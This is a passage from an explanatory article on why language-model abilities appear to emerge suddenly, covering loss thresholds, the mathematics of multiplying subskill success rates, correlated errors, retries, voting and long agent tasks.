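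In these runs the probability of the correct token stayed very small and then leapt between two neighbouring saved copies of the model, at most 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The measure is the probability of a single token, so the leap can't come from multiplying probabilities across tokens or from applying a pass mark. It coincided with a change in the attention heads, the parts of the network that select which earlier tokens to draw on. One head began to attend to the previous token and another to the token to be copied. When Baherwani and colleagues imposed the later attention patterns of 16 heads on the copy saved just before the leap, they recovered most of the improvement. The task needed both kinds of attention, so success did depend on a combination of parts, but at least some of those parts appeared abruptly themselves. The models are tiny by current standards, and the main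 analysis uses a single prompt for each task.

### A threshold in training loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) keep the idea of a threshold but define it by training loss. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and plotted test scores against training loss. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for longer did about as well as a larger one with the same loss.

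Scores improved from the start on eight of the twelve tests. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually. Those four were MMLU and a Chinese counterpart, both collections of exam questions, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Du and colleagues therefore define emergence as Wei and colleagues do, but with loss in place of model size.

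They checked whether the scoring caused the jump. On the exam questions, the probability of the correct option began to rise at the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score had been improving before that point, but only towards 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of the four options 25%. A model can make this improvement by becoming less confident in bad guesses, without knowing any more answers. This weakens the LaMDA result, because a smooth Brier curve may include improvement unrelated to the task.

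A loss threshold of 2.2 describes the curves without explaining them. The low end of a product curve also looks flat on an ordinary test, particularly GSM8K, where a model has to get several steps right. It is harder to explain with the product model why different tasks start improving at the same loss. Tasks that need different numbers of steps and skills should start improving at different losses, and it would be surprising if the losses happened to match for one-letter exam answers and multi-step mathematics problems. A shared subskill that develops late could account for the match. The multiple-choice format can't be the whole explanation, since GSM8K doesn't use it and a reading test with a format similar to MMLU's improved from the start. Du and colleagues suggest that the tasks that improve late do so because they are more difficult.

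The Qwen2.5 runs are also a problem for the loss account. Their training losses formed one group but their MMLU results formed two, so training loss can't have determined which runs would succeed. Those models were small and partly reset, and larger ones may vary less. The loss value of 2.2 is also specific to one mixture of text and one tokenizer, as Du and colleagues acknowledge, so nobody can infer the abilities of another developer's model by comparing its loss with 2.2.

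### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

Four kinds of measurement would separate these accounts, at least in their simplest forms.

| Measurement | Marking multiplies tokens | Task multiplies skills | Each run learns it or doesn't | Loss threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each subskill on its own | Success per token climbs smoothly | Every skill climbs smoothly, and the product matches the whole task | At least one skill jumps within a run | At least one skill stays at chance until the threshold |
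| Partial credit for the same answers | The rise starts earlier | The rise starts earlier only if each skill leaves its own trace in the answer | The jump remains | The turning point remains |
| Many seeds at each size | One group | One group | Two groups | Runs with equal loss score alike |
| More repetitions of one skill | Success falls geometrically | Success falls geometrically | The two groups remain | Onset stays at the same loss |

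Varying the number of repetitions gives the most exact prediction. If a model gets 80% of five-digit sums right, multiplication predicts 64% for ten-digit sums. The test is fair only if each digit is as easy in a long sum as in a short one, so the researcher has to measure the error per digit at both lengths. When a task combines different subskills, the researcher has to list them before seeing the composite scores.

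Some of the accounts can be true together. Each skill may appear abruptly within a run, while the rates at which skills appear still multiply across runs. If five skills each appear independently in 80% of runs, about 33% of runs should have all five, and only those runs should succeed at the task. To check this, a researcher needs to know which skills each run has, as well as how often the runs succeed.

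Existing experiments provide some of the evidence needed to tell whether the jump is in the system or in the score. Schaeffer and colleagues varied the length of the answer and gave partial credit, but tested only one model of each size. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 addition networks of each size, but tested them only on sums of one length. Training hundreds of these small networks is feasible, so someone could test each one on sums of several lengths and score single-digit addition and carrying separately.

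## Whether multiplication can make progress accelerate

A composite success rate that stays near zero and then climbs appears to speed up, even if the subskills improve at a constant pace. Progress accelerates in a stricter sense if later tenfold increases in network size cut the composite loss by a larger factor than earlier ones. Forecasts of large models' scores based on small models would then be too low. Hu and colleagues proved that multiplying success rates can't cause this stricter kind of acceleration if each rate follows a power law. They also found tasks on which progress did seem to accelerate, and proposed a different explanation for them.

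### Measuring success rates of one in 100,000

Researchers looking for acceleration need the success rates of small models that nearly always fail, which an ordinary test with one answer per item can record as zero. Hu and colleagues began with a pilot on Emoji Movie, the BIG-bench task of naming a film from a row of emoji. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters got none of the 41 items right when it answered each one once. With 10,000 answers per item, it got 31 of them, about three-quarters, right at least once.

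The repeated-sampling method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until a fixed number of them, r, pass, with r set at one or two. If that takes K answers, the estimated success rate is r/K, the value that makes the observed result most probable. Easy questions finish quickly, so most of the computation goes to the hard ones. Sampling also stops if a question reaches 100,000 answers, or 10,000 for programming problems.

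The method needs tasks on which guessing almost never works. Nine emoji items were removed because their answers were films with common words as titles, such as *Big* and *Soul*, which small models guessed correctly by chance about as often as large ones did.

They then trained two series of seven models, one on code and the other on a mixture of code and general text. In each series, they used the six smaller models to forecast the performance of the largest. The 6.6% forecast came from scores averaged over all 164 programming problems in the HumanEval test. Fitting a separate curve to each problem and averaging the forecasts gave 5.987%, compared with a measured 5.990%. For problems that the small models hardly ever solved, they estimated the success rate from the model's loss on a reference solution.

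The match was this close partly by luck. The same procedure was off by 1.7% of the measured value on questions about dates, by 2.9% on HumanEval in the other series, and by 19% on Emoji Movie, where the simpler fit did better. The largest model was also only 1.6 times the size of the next largest, so the forecasts extrapolated only a short way.

### A scale on which power laws are straight

Hu and colleagues define acceleration with the quantity

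F(N) = log(−log P),

where P is the success rate of a model with N parameters and the logarithms are natural. Since −log P is the composite loss, F is the logarithm of that loss and falls as the model improves. It is 2.44 at a success rate of 1 in 100,000, 0.83 at 10% and −2.25 at 90%. They sort tasks by the shape of F plotted against log N:

- *Scaling-law growth* is a straight line. Each tenfold increase in size cuts the loss by the same factor.
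- *Sub-scaling growth* is a convex curve, which falls and gradually flattens. Each tenfold increase cuts the loss by a smaller factor than the last.
- *Super-scaling growth*, which they also call accelerated emergence, is a concave curve, which falls more and more steeply.

On an ordinary chart of scores, all three look like exponential growth once the score becomes noticeable, so a sudden-looking rise is not evidence of acceleration in this sense.

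### Why a product slows down

Their Theorem 2 concerns a task with several steps, where the loss on each step follows a power law in N with its own difficulty c and exponent a. With x = log N, the loss on step i is Lᵢ = cᵢe^(−aᵢx).

1. The success rates multiply, so the losses add. The composite loss is L = ΣLᵢ, and F = log L.
2. The slope of F is −Σwᵢaᵢ, where wᵢ = Lᵢ/L is the share of the composite loss that comes from step i. The task's current rate of improvement is therefore an average of the steps' exponents, weighted by how much of the loss each step causes.
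3. The second derivative of F is Σwᵢaᵢ² − (Σwᵢaᵢ)². This is the weighted variance of the exponents, which can't be negative. F is therefore convex, or straight if all the exponents are equal.

Hu and colleagues reach the third result with an equivalent argument that uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The steps that improve fastest soon contribute little to the loss. Most of the remaining loss then comes from the slowest step, so the task's rate of improvement falls towards that step's rate.

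Suppose a task has two steps. The fast one has an exponent of 0.6 and starts with a loss of 8, and the slow one has an exponent of 0.2 and starts with a loss of 2.

| Size of network | Loss, fast step | Loss, slow step | Composite loss | Composite success | Cut in composite loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.005% | |
| 10 | 2.01 | 1.26 | 3.27 | 3.8% | 3.1-fold |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.30 | 27% | 2.5-fold |
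| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 53% | 2.1-fold |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 71% | 1.8-fold |

The proportional improvement shrinks in every row, even though the score seems to take off after the network has grown tenfold. A forecaster who drew a straight line for F through the first two rows would predict 89% for the largest network, which gets 71%. Multiplying unequal steps makes forecasts too high, whereas acceleration would make them too low.

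With k equal steps, F = log k + log c − a log N. The extra steps raise the line by log k, which delays the rise in the success rate by (ln k)/a in ln N, but they don't change the line's slope. Even if the curve for a single step bends, k identical steps have k times the loss of one, so the curve moves up by log k and keeps its shape.

The theorem also doesn't require the steps to be independent. If each step's success rate is measured only on attempts where all the earlier steps succeeded, the product of these rates equals the overall success rate exactly, by the definition of conditional probability. Correlated failures matter here only if they stop these conditional rates from following power laws.

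### Competing routes to the same answer

Hu and colleagues suggest instead that a network may contain several circuits, or internal mechanisms, that can each solve the task. They took the idea from research on *grokking*, in which a network that has memorized its training examples starts to get new ones right after much more training. On one account, a circuit that has learned the rule gradually displaces one that has memorized the examples. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024), a self-described preliminary study, extends this account to network size. In its experiments with small networks, memorization became less efficient relative to the general rule as the networks grew.

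Theorem 3 assumes that every circuit follows its own power law and that the network succeeds as often as its best circuit does. Hu and colleagues call this majority voting, though the formula takes the maximum. Each circuit's F is a straight line, and the task's F is the lowest of these lines at each size. The lower edge of a set of straight lines can only bend downwards, so the task's F is concave.

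For example, suppose that a memorizing circuit starts with a loss of 4 and has an exponent of 0.1, while a general one starts with a loss of 40 and has an exponent of 0.6. The memorizing circuit does better until the network is 100 times its starting size, and by then the success rate has risen only from 1.8% to 8%. Then the general circuit takes over, and the next tenfold increase in size brings the success rate to 53%. Nobody could have predicted this jump from the smaller networks' scores, because those scores came from the memorizing circuit.

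The two theorems imply that adding alternative routes to a task can produce the bend, but adding necessary steps can't. A task that needs only one route to work benefits from its fastest route, whereas one that needs every part to work is held back by its slowest part.

### Tasks that seemed to accelerate

The evidence comes from eight BIG-bench tasks in which the model is given four examples of an odd pattern and has to continue it. One task is to rewrite the date 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!, and others are to copy or reverse a list of letters. An earlier version of the paper covered four of these tasks and found a concave F on all four. The published version covered all eight and found a concave F on five. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 answers, which left too few points to judge the shape.

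For the concave curves, a formula based on two competing circuits fitted better than a straight line. That was to be expected, because the formula has four adjustable numbers to the line's two, includes the line as a special case, and was fitted to at most seven model sizes. Hu and colleagues didn't look for the circuits inside the models, and they write that their validation of the hypothesis "is superficial" and that the underlying mechanism remains unknown.

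They also report that progress slowed slightly on one task, reversing letters, and suggest that its multiple steps may be the cause. That would fit Theorem 2, but the five tasks on which progress accelerated include a second letter-reversing task, with equally long lists in the examples they print, so the number of steps can hardly explain both results.

Several ordinary things can bend F downwards without any new circuit. One is guessing, which works like a route with an exponent of zero, so F stays level until skill produces more correct answers than guessing does. This may matter for the two-digit arithmetic task, also among the five, where success never got much above 2%. A model that replied with any plausible number would be right perhaps once in a hundred tries. Hu and colleagues note that larger models do worse on this task and say that the trend needs further study.

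Averaging over questions of different difficulty can also make progress appear to accelerate when it is steady on each question. For example, an easy question and a hard one might have starting losses of 1 and 100 and the same exponent of 0.5. Every hundredfold increase in model size then cuts the loss on both questions tenfold. But the loss calculated from their average success rate falls 2.1-fold, then 2.0-fold, then 7.9-fold, because the average stalls near 50% until the model begins to solve the hard question. Hu and colleagues point out that OpenAI guarded against this when forecasting GPT-4's programming scores by sorting the problems into groups of similar difficulty. For the pattern tasks, though, Hu and colleagues fitted only the averages, over 20 questions per task, reasoning that such uniform questions might not vary in difficulty.

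*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) describes a related mistake. If a model always solves half the questions and never solves the rest, its average success rate is 50%. A naive calculation then gives it a 75% chance of solving a question in two tries, but the true figure is still 50%. The paper therefore models the spread of success rates across questions as well as their average.

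### If the steps don't follow power laws

Theorem 2 assumes that each step follows a power law, which real steps may not do, but the proof extends easily to any smooth curves. The second derivative of the composite F is then the weighted average of the steps' second derivatives plus the weighted variance of their slopes. The variance term comes from the multiplication and is never negative, so multiplication never adds acceleration. A product can still accelerate if at least one of its steps does.

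A subskill's progress could accelerate without anything dramatic happening inside the network. If a subskill follows a logistic curve in log N, its F is concave, and the proportional rate at which its loss shrinks more than doubles as success rises from 10% to 90%. Hu and colleagues' definition would class this as accelerated emergence, because it counts anything faster than a power law as accelerated, though the power law is only one possible baseline. With ten equal subskills of this kind, the rate increases by only about 11% as composite success rises from 10% to 90%, because each subskill is already near the top of its curve. The logistic fits by Truong and colleagues make subskills of this kind a real possibility.

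Answers in the copying task are lists of letters that must match exactly, so the probability of a correct answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the task's F is concave, the probability of at least one token must have accelerated. That fits the Pythia runs that Baherwani and colleagues studied, in which the probability of a single copied token jumped when the right attention heads formed. However, those jumps happened during training, whereas these curves compare finished models of different sizes.

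Hu and colleagues became more cautious between versions. The earlier version concluded by "refuting prevailing hypotheses", including multi-step reasoning. It also reserved the term "emergent abilities" for tasks with a concave F, so a product of power laws didn't qualify however suddenly its score rose. The published abstract says only that the results "imply" that competing circuits "might be responsible" for accelerated emergence, although the introduction still claims to "exclude" the multi-step explanation. That claim is justified for a concave F with power-law steps, but not for the long flat stretch and later climb that first made people talk about emergence, because a product of power laws produces that pattern without any acceleration.

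### Later tests

The models in these experiments had at most 2.4 billion parameters, but later studies have used larger ones. Krajewski and colleagues studied models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted a formula in which F is a straight line against the logarithm of training computation. They compared it with a more flexible formula for accuracy that allows one change of slope. The flexible formula predicted the larger runs better on six of the twelve tests and worse on the other six. Its average error was 2.5 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the simpler formula. On GSM8K, where the problems take several steps, the errors were 8.1 and 5.6 points. A consistent bend in F should have given the flexible formula an advantage. However, Krajewski and colleagues had left out runs that scored close to chance, and they caution that composite tasks can look step-like.

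Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* that progress slowed. They tested Pythia models of 14 million to 12 billion parameters on 128 GSM8K problems and fitted a power law plus a constant to the loss. The constant acts like a step that never improves, so F is convex. With one attempt per problem, the constant was about 2, which would cap the success rate at 14%. When they treated parameter count and amount of training text as separate variables, it was 3.87, which would cap the rate at 2%. Neither cap can be a real limit of the task, since the errors that Krajewski and colleagues report imply scores of nearly 60% for their largest models. With 100 attempts per problem, the constant almost vanished and F became nearly straight, so the shape of the curve depends on how many attempts the scoring allows.

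Neither study measured the steps separately. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) did so for 19 language models, on problems that in one part of the test end with a simple division. A linear regression fitted to the weaker models predicted the accuracy of the top five at every intermediate step, but failed at the last one. The paper attributes this to accumulated errors, since division is hardly an emergent ability. The result supports the idea that multiplication can make a final score look sudden, but it doesn't test acceleration, because a straight line fitted to raw accuracy would also miss the foot of an ordinary power-law curve. And if errors had been accumulating, the step before the last should also have begun to depart from the line, but only the last step did.

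## Correlated subskills, retries and alternative routes

Multiplying separately measured success rates assumes that the subskills are independent, which the theorem from Hu and colleagues does not. The product is also inaccurate if the system can retry after a mistake or do the task another way.

### Failures that coincide

For two subskills with success rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both succeed is

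P = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, and the second term is their covariance. If both subskills have the same success rate p, the covariance is ρp(1 − p), which *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses for the votes of language models, and the formula becomes P = p² + ρp(1 − p). With a correlation of 0.5, two subskills that each succeed 80% of the time succeed together 72% of the time, compared with 64% if they were independent.

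Whatever the correlations, the composite rate for k required subskills lies between two bounds:

1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ) ≤ P ≤ min pᵢ,

with zero as the lower bound if the left side is negative. As with the baker, P is lowest when failures never coincide and highest when they coincide as much as possible. For subskills at 90% and 60%, the range is 50% to 60%, and the correlation can't exceed 0.41 because the rates are unequal.

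A system's success rate on the whole task therefore can't exceed its success rate on the weakest required subskill. If a system completes the task more often than it passes a separate test of a supposedly required subskill, correlation between subskills can't be the reason. Either the task doesn't require that subskill, or the separate test was harder than what the task requires.

With more than two subskills, the correlation between pairs no longer determines P. Suppose that ten subskills, each at 80%, succeed or fail together on half of all attempts and independently on the other half. Every pair then has a correlation of 0.5, and P is 45%. If the subskills instead have a shared success rate that varies between attempts, following a Beta distribution (a flexible family for quantities between 0 and 1) with the same average and correlation, P is 54%, compared with 11% for independent subskills.

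Correlation of this kind can remove the flat stretch that the product model is supposed to explain. In the half-and-half case, the composite rate reaches 10% when each subskill reaches 20%, whereas ten independent subskills would each have to reach 79%.

Mistakes cluster in AI agents, systems that work through a task in many steps using software tools. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that one wrong step makes the next roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. Suppose a step fails 2% of the time after a correct step and 24% of the time after a wrong one. About 2.6% of all steps are then wrong. Multiplying the average success rate over 50 steps would predict that 27% of runs contain no mistakes, but the true figure is 36%, because mistakes are concentrated in runs that have already gone wrong. If any mistake fails the whole task, the success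 rate depends only on the rate of first mistakes.

### Tasks of uneven difficulty

The formula also underestimates success when a researcher applies it to a value of p averaged over many tasks. If p varies between tasks, the average of p^k is larger than the k-th power of the average p, because easy tasks contribute most of the successes.

Suppose that p follows the Beta(9, 1) distribution across tasks, which has density 9p⁸ and an average of 90%. Within any one task, all k subskills have the same rate and are independent. The average composite success rate is

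∫₀¹ p^k · 9p⁸ dp = 9/(9 + k).

For 50 subskills, the average success rate is 15%, whereas the plain product, 0.9⁵⁰, is 0.5%. For 100 subskills, the figures are 8% and 0.003%. Doubling the number of subskills roughly halves the average success rate but squares the plain product. The tasks that the system completes are unrepresentative because, with 50 subskills per task, their subskills have an average success rate of 98%.

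A researcher who pooled all these tasks would find that two subskills of the same task correlate at only 0.09. This correlation raises P only slightly for a task with two subskills, from 81% to 82%, but it raises P by a factor of 30 for a task with 50.

Uneven difficulty also slows the rise. With α in place of 9, the average composite rate is α/(α + k), and the average loss per subskill is 1/α. To take the composite rate from 10% to 90%, that loss has to fall 81-fold, compared with about 22-fold when all tasks are equally hard. Adding subskills still delays the rise without changing either ratio.

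Unevenness among the subskills of a single task has the opposite effect, lowering the task's success rate. Ten independent subskills at 80% each give a task success rate of 10.7%, but five at 99% and five at 61%, which have the same average, give 8.0%.

Results from recent models show that multiplying an average pass rate can greatly underestimate how often a model succeeds on every attempt at a task. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave a range of models 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. An attempt passed only if it met all of the task's checks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of attempts, and its estimated rate of passing all 20 attempts at a task was 47.5%, compared with the 0.03% expected if every task had been equally hard. For Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, the pass rate was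 57.4% and the all-20 estimate was 17.6%. These estimates are somewhat generous because they raise each task's measured pass rate to the 20th power, so a task with 19 passes out of 20 counts as 36% rather than zero.

The 20 attempts here repeat a whole task, so the result doesn't show how subskills combine within it. It does show that success rates vary widely between tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore calculates the rate at which all attempts succeed for each task, then averages across tasks. Anyone testing the product model on a benchmark should do the same.

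### Trying again

Ten steps at 80% each give a composite rate of 11% if every step has one chance. If the system can tell when a step has failed and may try it up to n times, the rate becomes

P = (1 − (1 − p)^n)^k.

Allowing three tries at each step raises the success rate to 99.2% per step and 92% for the whole task. The formula has the same form as the toy model from Okawa and colleagues, with tries in place of training steps, so the number of tries needed per step grows only with the logarithm of k, the number of steps in the task.

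Retrying the whole task is much less effective than retrying single steps. With ten tries at the task and someone who can recognize a correct result, the success rate is 1 − (1 − 0.107)^10, or 68%. If every try runs to the end, this takes about 63 steps on average, compared with about 12 when the system retries single steps.

These figures assume that the system catches every mistake. An undetected mistake ends the retries and spoils the task:

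| Share of wrong steps detected | Up to three tries per step | Unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 92% | 100% |
| 90% | 74% | 78% |
| 50% | 30% | 31% |
| 0% | 11% | 11% |

With unlimited tries, a step ends up correct with probability p/(p + (1 − p)u), where p is the chance that a single try is correct and u is the share of wrong results that pass the check. Only a better check or a better system can raise that limit.

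A fallible check causes even more errors when the system usually fails, because there are more wrong results for it to miss. With ten tries at the whole task and a check that catches 90% of wrong results, the system delivers a correct result 48% of the time and a wrong one 40% of the time.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming. They drew at least 200 solutions per problem from each model on the HumanEval benchmark, kept those that passed its standard tests, and ran them against a larger hidden set of tests. Weaker models' passing solutions were wrong more often. Some weaker models therefore could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many tries they had. When Stroebl and colleagues penalized wrong answers, the best number of tries was often below ten, and for weak models it could be zero.

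Agents sometimes fail to catch mistakes even when they have evidence of them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs and found that 72% contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on that evidence.

Error detection does not necessarily improve as the subskills do. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a comparison of three models in which GPT-3.5, the weakest, corrected 26.8% of its own errors and the strongest corrected 16.7%. One proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. Three older models are weak evidence for a trend, but the result is a reason not to assume that the detection rate stays fixed as p rises.

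### Why repeated attempts follow a power law

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested whole-task retries in *Large Language Monkeys*. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, a DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% with one attempt each. With 250 attempts per fault, at least one attempt succeeded for 56% of the faults, compared with 43% for the best published single-attempt result at the time. This is still far below what the formula predicts if every fault were equally hard, which is 82% after only ten attempts.

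Coding tasks come with automatic tests, but 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same solution. Without such tests, most of the benefit of extra attempts disappeared. On a sample of problems from the MATH mathematics test, a small Llama 3 model found the correct answer at least once for 82.9% of problems in 100 attempts and for 98.4% in 10,000. When Brown and colleagues had to choose an answer by majority vote or with a model that scores answers, the best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% with the same increase in attempts.

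The negative logarithm of the average success rate across problems also fell roughly as a power of the number of attempts. This is odd because, on a single problem with success rate p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks exponentially.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed that the chance of every attempt failing declines exponentially on individual problems. They tested this on 128 MATH problems and on 159 harmful requests that researchers had tried to trick models into answering. They traced the slower decline in the average to a small number of very hard problems, which remain unsolved long after the easy ones have been solved. If success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, for example, the average chance of failure after n attempts is 1/(n + 1). After nine attempts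 it is still 10%, compared with 0.2% for a problem with a 50% success rate.

They proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of success rates behaves like p^(b−1) near zero, and that the converse holds under mild conditions. For a Beta(α, β) distribution, the exponent is α. One model in the data, a small Llama 3, improved faster than any power law, and it was the only one with no group of nearly impossible requests.

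The product over many subskills behaves symmetrically to this result. For the same Beta distribution, the average of p^k falls as k^(−β), which depends on the density near 100%. The average score is therefore not enough to predict how a benchmark responds to retries, which depends on the tasks the system almost never gets right, or to longer tasks, which depends on the tasks where it almost never makes a mistake.

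Retrying the same problem can therefore waste attempts. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) compared two ways of allocating a small Llama model's 1,319 attempts across 1,319 school mathematics problems. The model solved 33.6% of the problems when it kept trying each one until it succeeded, and 81.3% when it moved on after every attempt.

### Voting on every step

Even if nobody can check a step, a system can attempt it several times and compare the answers. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Earlier models could usually solve it with five or six disks, but their success rate fell sharply with more. The paper used 20 disks, which requires at least 1,048,575 moves.

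Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a fresh call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The system kept sampling answers until one was v votes ahead of any other. If a single answer is right with probability p and there is one competing wrong answer, the vote picks the right one with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^v),

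and the whole task succeeds with that probability raised to the power of the number of steps. At a per-step success rate of 99.9%, the chance of a million correct moves without voting is effectively zero. A lead of two votes raises it to about 35%, and a lead of three to 99.9%. The lead needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even a model that gets each step right only 90% of the time would need a lead of just eight.

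The system solved the puzzle without a mistake using a lead of three. This was one run of one puzzle, and the model didn't have to find the strategy. The puzzle also suits the method unusually well, because the position contains all the information each new call needs and the error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks grew.

Voting depends on another kind of independence, between repeated answers to the same step. In a trial on 10,000 random steps, no step went wrong in both of two runs. But in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than would be expected if errors were independent, and one step needed 18 rounds. Discarding answers that were very long or badly formatted removed many of these double errors. Meyerson and colleagues warn that a single step with an abnormally high error rate can make a long task fail.

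*LEAD* (2026) found such steps in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. On its hard steps, the model kept choosing the same wrong move, and extra votes didn't help. The voting formula explains why. If the right answer to a step has a 40% chance and a single wrong answer has 60%, voting picks the right answer 23% of the time when it requires a lead of three votes, and 4% of the time when it requires a lead of eight. The success rate of the whole task can't exceed that of this step, however reliable the other steps are.

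Votes with correlated errors contain less information than the same number of independent votes. If the average correlation is ρ, N votes are worth about N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which count as 2.6 independent attempts. At that correlation, no number of attempts could count as more than 3.3. Telling the model to use a different strategy on each attempt didn't solve the problem.

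Asking different models may not make the errors independent either. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied rough numerical estimates. Repeated answers from one model were independent after subtracting its usual error on that question, but other models shared much of that error. Answers from different models correlated at 0.59, so 30 of them were equivalent to only 1.65 independent answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, so a perfect checker could have reached that score by picking the correct answers. Majority voting reached only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

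### Other ways to succeed

Carhart's second guidance system was a backup for one part of a missile. If step i has several independent routes, and route j works with probability pᵢⱼ, the general formula for required steps with alternative routes is

P = Πᵢ [1 − Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)].

The inner product is the chance that every route for a step fails. If each route is instead a way of doing the whole task, the analyst first multiplies the success rates along each route, then combines the routes' chances of failure. With ten steps at 80%, adding a second route for every step gives an overall success rate of 66%, compared with 20% for adding a second route for the whole task.

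Redundancy can smooth the composite curve or only move it, depending on how the alternative improves as the system grows. The table compares cases with ten equal subskills whose loss follows a power law in network size with an exponent of 0.5. For retries, the system is assumed to detect every failure.

| Change to the plain product | Network size at 10% success | Growth needed from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
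| None | 1 | 480-fold |
| Every step has a backup that always works half the time | 1/5 | 630-fold |
| Three tries at every step | 1/15 | 13-fold |
| Ten tries at the whole task | 1/4 | 8-fold |
| 40% of questions have a shortcut that needs only two subskills | 1/9 | 1,900-fold |
| Subskills succeed or fail together on half of all attempts | 1/49 | 6,500-fold |

A backup of fixed quality, such as a tool whose reliability doesn't depend on the network, mostly shifts the curve. It halves each step's failure rate at every network size, which is like making the steps easier.

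Retries make the rise in success earlier and steeper. Three tries turn a failure rate of q into q³, so each improvement in the subskill counts three times. With ten well-checked tries at the whole task, the entire rise happens within an eightfold increase in size. Without retries, a plain product would need an exponent of about 1.5 to rise that fast. Retries can't explain the jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic, because the model gave only one answer to each problem, and uneven difficulty would slow the rise on a real benchmark. But a system that checks its work and tries again could improve more abruptly than its subskills would suggest.

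The curve is smoother when the multiplication doesn't apply to some questions or attempts. The model starts to succeed on those early, while the remaining questions still need ten nearly perfect subskills. The competing circuits that Hu and colleagues proposed are also alternative routes, but inside the network.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested multiplication on real AI agent tasks in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*. They studied the milestone method, which divides a task into subtasks to estimate success rates too low to measure directly. They found that it underestimates the true rate on many real-world tasks, which they attribute to its restrictive assumptions. An agent might, for example, finish a task by a route that skips a milestone.

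*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) gives an example of how large the error can be. In a 2024 evaluation, researchers started an agent ten times from a prepared position at each of four milestones, and it failed all forty times. Multiplying the four results gave an upper estimate of less than 1 in 2,700 for the chance of completing the whole task. But an agent that reaches a milestone on its own may be in a better or worse position than the prepared one. If the prepared positions were no guide to how the agent would do after reaching a milestone on its own, only the ten failures at the first milestone would count, and the same statistical method would give an upper estimate of about 28%.

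## Long tasks as chains of steps

Four milestones are a coarse way to divide a task. An agent repairing a software fault takes many smaller steps, and most of them use the same few skills: reading a file, choosing a change, running a command. If each step succeeds with probability p and nothing can be repaired, the product model gives the agent a chance of p^n of completing n steps. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s and taking logarithms gives the longest chain that it completes at that rate:

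n = ln s / ln p.

| Success per step | Steps completed 50% of the time | 80% of the time | 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When p is close to 1, the chain length that a model completes half the time is about 0.69 divided by the failure rate per step, so halving the failure rate doubles the length. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that short tests can hide progress. A rise from 99% to 99.5% looks trivial on a test of single steps, but it raises that length from 69 steps to 138. Gains in accuracy per step can therefore shrink while the length of chain a model can complete grows exponentially.

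The argument's two assumptions, a constant error rate and no self-correction, come from the computer scientist Yann LeCun. In 2023 he drew the more pessimistic conclusion that a language model's small errors must compound until any long enough output goes wrong. Both arguments use the same formula but differ over whether p is fixed.

If the loss on each step follows a power law in network size N with exponent a, the 50% length grows in proportion to N^a. A network ten times as large completes chains about twice as long at a = 0.3 and about three times as long at a = 0.5. The length of chain a system can complete therefore increases smoothly, even when success on a task of any fixed length appears to jump.

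### A failure rate per minute

Real tasks don't come divided into steps, and p depends on how finely someone divides them, as it did with Carhart's missiles. The continuous version of the model avoids this problem by giving the agent a constant *hazard rate*, a fixed chance of failing in each minute of the task, given that it hasn't failed already. With a hazard rate of λ per minute, the chance of completing a task of t minutes is e^(−λt). This chance is the same whether an analyst treats an hour of work as one 60-minute task or six 10-minute ones.

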